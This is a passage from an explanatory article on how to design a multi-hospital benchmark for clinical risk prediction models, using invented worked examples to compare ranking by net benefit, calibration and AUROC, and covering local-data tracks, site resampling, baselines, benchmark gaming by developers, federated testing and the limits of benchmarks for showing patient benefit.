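A hypothetical leaderboard tests three models at four hidden sites with 10,000 patients each. For simplicity, every model gives each patient a risk of either 1% or 11%, and clinicians act on those with 11%. A model's expected number of events at a site is therefore 100 plus a tenth of the number of patients it gives a risk of 11%.

| Model and site (invented numbers) | Events | True positives | False positives | Expected events | O:E ratio | Net benefit, 5% threshold |
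|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Site 1 | 100 | 80 | 1,584 | 266 | 0.38 | −0.0003 |
| A, Site 2 | 200 | 160 | 1,568 | 273 | 0.73 | 0.0077 |
| A, Site 3 | 200 | 160 | 1,568 | 273 | 0.73 | 0.0077 |
| A, Site 4 | 300 | 240 | 1,552 | 279 | 1.07 | 0.0158 |
| B, Site 1 | 100 | 70 | 990 | 206 | 0.49 | 0.0018 |
| B, Site 2 | 200 | 140 | 980 | 212 | 0.94 | 0.0088 |
| B, Site 3 | 200 | 140 | 980 | 212 | 0.94 | 0.0088 |
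| B, Site 4 | 300 | 210 | 970 | 218 | 1.38 | 0.0159 |
| C, Site 1 | 100 | 35 | 165 | 120 | 0.83 | 0.0026 |
| C, Site 2 | 200 | 125 | 775 | 190 | 1.05 | 0.0084 |
| C, Site 3 | 200 | 120 | 780 | 190 | 1.05 | 0.0079 |
| C, Site 4 | 300 | 200 | 1,300 | 250 | 1.20 | 0.0132 |

At Site 1, for instance, Model B selects 70 + 990 = 1,060 patients. Its predicted risks add up to 100 + 106 = 206 expected events, and 100 occur, so the O:E ratio is 100/206 = 0.49. The net benefit is (70 − 990/19)/10,000 = 0.0018.

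When a model gives only two different risks, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Across all four sites, Model A gives the higher risk to 640 of the 800 patients with events (80%) and the lower risk to 32,928 of the 39,200 without (84%), so its pooled AUROC is 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.80 for Model B and 0.76 for Model C.

| Invented numbers | Pooled AUROC | Average net benefit | Worst-site O:E ratio | Sites with O:E from 0.8 to 1.25 |
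|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0.82** | 0.0077 | 0.38 | 1 of 4 |
| Model B | 0.80 | **0.0088** | 0.49 | 2 of 4 |
| Model C | 0.76 | 0.0080 | **0.83** | **4 of 4** |

Each of the three models ranks first on a different measure. Model A finds the most events, 80 more than Model B, but it leads to 2,352 more needless actions. That is 29 for each extra event, and clinicians accept only 19. Model B has the highest net benefit overall, but its predicted risks at Site 1 are twice as high as they should be. Model C's predicted risks are the most accurate, never wrong by more than a factor of 1.2, but it finds 80 fewer events than Model B.

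Choosing how to combine the sites is partly a choice about whose interests matter most.

| Way to combine sites | Whom it serves | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by patients | A health system that will use one model everywhere | Large sites can hide a failure at a small one |
| Average, equal weight per site | A hospital that has no reason to think itself unusual | Good sites can still offset a bad one |
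| Worst site | Patients at unusual hospitals, and regulators who must prevent harm | Depends heavily on chance and on the number of sites |
| Share of sites within a tolerance | A hospital that wants to know its chance of a good result | A near miss counts the same as a disaster |

Average net benefit also gives more weight to sites where the condition is common. Site 4 accounts for 45% of Model B's total. Dividing each site's net benefit by its prevalence before averaging doesn't change the models' ranking, but it narrows Model B's lead over Model C to 0.40 against 0.38.

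Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026), in *MedFL-Stress*, argue for reporting the worst site. They simulated differences between hospitals' brain scans and measured how well models outlined tumours, scoring overlap from 0 to 1. Even a model trained on all the data scored 0.055 lower at its worst hospital than at its best, and the usual average hides this gap. The method with the highest score at its worst hospital beat the standard method by a margin that chance could explain. Chance has a larger effect on the worst result when there are more sites. With 100 events at each site, a perfectly calibrated model would typically appear wrong by a factor of 1.15 at the worst of 4 sites and 1.23 at the worst of 20.

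The easiest result for a hospital to use is the share of sites where a model is useful, and researchers can estimate this for hospitals they have not tested. Wynants, Riley and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, proposed a joint meta-analysis of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence to calculate the probability that a model would be useful at a new centre. A model is useful if it has a higher net benefit than both acting on everybody and acting on nobody.

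Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025), in *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models*, applied this to ADNEX and an older ovarian tumour score, the RMI. The average AUROCs were fairly close, at 0.92 for ADNEX and 0.85 for the RMI, but the probability of being useful at a new centre for deciding which patients to refer to a cancer specialist was 96% for ADNEX and 15% for the RMI. The RMI found only 61% of cancers. At the average sensitivities and specificities and a 10% threshold, the RMI is better than referring everybody only where fewer than about 21% of tumours are malignant, compared with about 55% for ADNEX. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, and too few reported calibration for the researchers to assess it. A benchmark can avoid the second problem by collecting calibration results from every site.

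A reasonable rule is to rank entries by net benefit, weighting each site equally, and to report the worst site and the share within the tolerance alongside the ranking. The organizers should also flag any entry that is clearly worse at any site than acting on nobody or on everybody. Model A's −0.0003 at Site 1 is too close to zero to flag.

### 7. Run separate tracks by local data

Some hospitals know nothing about their event rate, some know only the rate, and others have outcomes for a few hundred patients. The benchmark should therefore have four tracks: no local data, local prevalence only, 100 local patients, and 500 local patients.

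The winner can change between tracks. Model B has the same sensitivity and specificity at every site, so only the prevalence differs. If its developers adjust its predicted risks from the 2% training prevalence to each site's prevalence, its O:E ratios become 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.94, and it beats Model C on the worst-site measure. The same correction would be wrong for Model C, which already selects fewer patients where the condition is less common. It would change Model C's O:E ratio at Site 1 from 0.83 to 1.66.

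With only 100 local patients, it is often best to leave a decent model unchanged, as in Ebrahim's simulations. This track would reward developers who do so. Even with 500 patients, one lucky sample could decide the ranking, so the organizers should draw many local samples from each site, run every entry on all of them and average the results. They should take these samples from an earlier period than the test patients, as a hospital would have to.

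All this requires teams to submit working programs, because predictions alone cannot show how a program adapts. It also multiplies the computing.

### 8. Resample sites, not patients

Patients at the same hospital resemble each other. In the ovarian tumour data of Barreñada and colleagues, 15% of the variation in the log-odds of malignancy was between centres. A confidence interval computed by resampling patients reflects how much a model's score would vary with new patients at the same four hospitals, but leaderboard readers want to know how the model would perform at other hospitals.

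Model B's lead over Model C, measured in extra events found per 10,000 patients after subtracting the needless actions, is −8 at Site 1, 4 at Site 2, 9 at Site 3 and 27 at Site 4. The average is 8, or 0.0008 in net benefit. Resampling the sites means drawing four at random, allowing repeats, and averaging again. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely draws, and Model C has the higher average net benefit in 27 of them, about 11%.

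Resampling so few sites understates the uncertainty. A standard t-interval for the four differences runs from −0.0015 to 0.0032, so the leaderboard should show the two models as tied on net benefit. Adding patients at the same sites would barely narrow this interval. Narrowing it substantially would require more sites, which are the most expensive part of the benchmark.

### 9. Include baselines

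Every leaderboard should include four simple baselines: acting on everybody, acting on nobody, a constant forecast at the local prevalence, and a penalised logistic regression trained on the same data as the other entries. At the four invented sites, acting on everybody has an average net benefit of −0.0316, compared with 0 for acting on nobody.

The constant forecast gives every patient at a site that site's prevalence. Its O:E ratio is 1 at every site, so it would beat all three models if the organizers ranked entries by worst-site O:E ratio. Its net benefit at a 5% threshold is 0 because it never selects anyone. Its pooled AUROC is 0.60, which comes entirely from comparing patients at different sites.

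Logistic regression is a baseline for judging whether added complexity is justified. If an entry cannot beat FLIC, the penalised version that Ebrahim used, a hospital has little reason to adopt a larger program.

### Simulated patients with known risks

In a simulated test set, the organizers choose each patient's true risk, which nobody can observe in real patients. A semi-synthetic version, called a plasmode, keeps real patients' measurements and generates only the outcomes from a formula.

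The organizers can then compare each predicted risk directly with the true one. They can also score the true risks as an entry, to show the best possible score. Finally, they can add known faults, such as laboratory results that are too high at one site or unrecorded events at another, and see which entries still perform well.

Simulated patients can't show how common such faults are in real hospitals. The results also depend on the formula, so logistic regression will do well if the formula is itself a logistic regression. Ebrahim compared the conclusions from 48 fixed scenarios with results from 1,000 randomly drawn ones, and the two agreed in only 12 to 15 of the 48 cases, depending on the model. Organizers should therefore draw simulated scenarios at random and keep the scores out of the main ranking.

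### Gaming and defences

Developers can raise a score without improving the model, for example if the model learns to recognise the hospital, as the pneumonia networks did. Hiding whole sites makes this harder, and calculating the AUROC within each site means that recognising the hospital doesn't raise it. Using local information openly is legitimate in the tracks that provide it.

A model that predicts the same risk for every patient can rank well if a benchmark ranks entries by calibration alone. Ranking by net benefit or a strictly proper score prevents this, and including the constant forecast as a baseline lets readers see whether an entry does any better.

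Repeated submissions are harder to guard against, because teams can learn something about the hidden patients from every score. Suppose a team predicts a 10% risk for every patient and gets back a log loss of 0.149. If the prevalence is π, the log loss for this forecast is 2.303π + 0.105(1 − π), so the team can work out that π is 2%. If the organizers return results for each site, Model B's developers can see the ratio of 0.49 at Site 1 and halve the model's predicted risks there, which would mean using local outcomes in a track that doesn't allow them.

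*MedBench v4* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI models, describes several defences. The correct answers never leave the server, the test items rotate at random, and the organizers lock the version of each submission and limit how often teams can submit. Rotation is difficult for a rare condition because every new set of 100 events requires another 5,000 patients. A design that needs fewer patients uses separate practice sites, returns only rounded overall scores from them, and allows one final submission to the sites that decide the ranking. The organizers publish each site's results after the competition closes.

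### Practical obstacles

Most hospitals cannot hand over patient records. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to liability for theft or misuse, privacy law, public distrust and the cost of preparing data. The hospital may also bear more of the risk than the developer while receiving less of the benefit. The MedPerf platform sends the model to the hospital and returns only the performance measures. An earlier paper, *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud*, describes a pilot challenge that would test programs inside several health systems' data repositories.

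The tumour competition used MedPerf. Zenk and colleagues report that setting up the software at all sites took several weeks, mostly because the organizers had to solve technical problems by email and video call. Five institutions could run only some of the models, and the organizers left four institutions out of the ranking. Ordinary risk models need far less computing than image models, but they depend more on how each hospital codes its records.

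The labels were also unreliable. An organizer checked 1,201 patients and found major errors in the reference outlines of 125 (10.4%). Of these errors, 54% were in the 20% of cases where a leading model agreed least with the reference. Organizers of a risk benchmark could start by checking patients whose recorded outcome contradicts the predictions of several good models. They should also check a random sample, because correcting only the disagreements would favour those models.

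Hospitals also define the same outcome differently. *ACES* (2024) presents software that lets researchers define a prediction task once and colleagues apply that definition to their own private datasets. A related project, MEDS-DEV, uses this approach to test methods for training models across datasets. Even with a shared definition, each site needs a chart review to find recording errors.

Treatment that prevents predicted events is the hardest obstacle. The organizers can ask sites to record treatments given after the prediction and report results separately for treated and untreated patients, but this can't remove the problem, because doctors choose whom to treat.

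### Performance in a benchmark and benefit to patients

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) object to using benchmarks as evidence that a clinical model is ready for use. They accept that benchmarks help to develop methods and find candidate models. But many health AI systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, and others with modest benchmark scores have brought clinical benefits. *Position* calls for more prospective studies, which follow patients while the model is running, and for policies that reward them.

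The objection is based on language models that do well on medical questions, and answering such questions is further from practice than predicting risks for real patients at unseen hospitals. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) partly defends benchmarks by attributing the gap between their results and practice mainly to unstated assumptions rather than bad test design. It acknowledges that no benchmark can settle some of these assumptions, such as whether a convenient outcome is a good proxy for the one that matters. Stating the decision and the moment of prediction makes several assumptions explicit, but it doesn't show what clinicians will do with the predicted risk.

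Even good performance after a hospital starts using a model does not prove that patients benefit. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with an advanced cancer, then reserves it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

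In an invented example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive six months with treatment and 30% without it.

| Invented numbers | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
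| Survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

One patient in ten dies because of the new policy, yet the model's AUROC rises. AUROC can also fall when a model helps patients, because if doctors start treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, and the treatment works, it prevents outcomes the model predicted. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUROC would then harm its patients.

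A calibration check, by contrast, would reveal the problem in the example, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, then for every kind of patient either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. Such a model is harmless but useless for deciding treatment. Routine recalibration is dangerous because it can hide the harm. If the hospital lowers the prediction for fast-growing tumours to 30%, the model becomes well calibrated again while the harmful policy continues.

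The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no predictor and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. They show that harm can go unnoticed, but not how often this happens. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster randomised trial, in which clinicians are randomly assigned to have access to the model or not.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the risks right at unseen hospitals, under the care patients received at the time? | The benchmark |
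| How much do the local prevalence or 500 local patients help? | The benchmark |
| Would acting on the model beat acting on everybody or nobody, if the assumed harms and benefits are right? | The benchmark |
| Does the model work on live records, in time for the decision? | A prospective trial run in which clinicians do not see the risks |
| Do clinicians change their decisions? | A prospective study with clinicians |
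| Do patients do better? | A randomised trial, preferably by cluster |

Trials are expensive when the outcome is rare because they need many patients. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 10,800 in each group to detect a fall in the outcome rate from 2% to 1.5% with 80% power, and one that randomised clinicians or clinics would need more. Few health systems could run such a trial for every model on a leaderboard, so the benchmark's practical use is to help choose the one or two worth testing.
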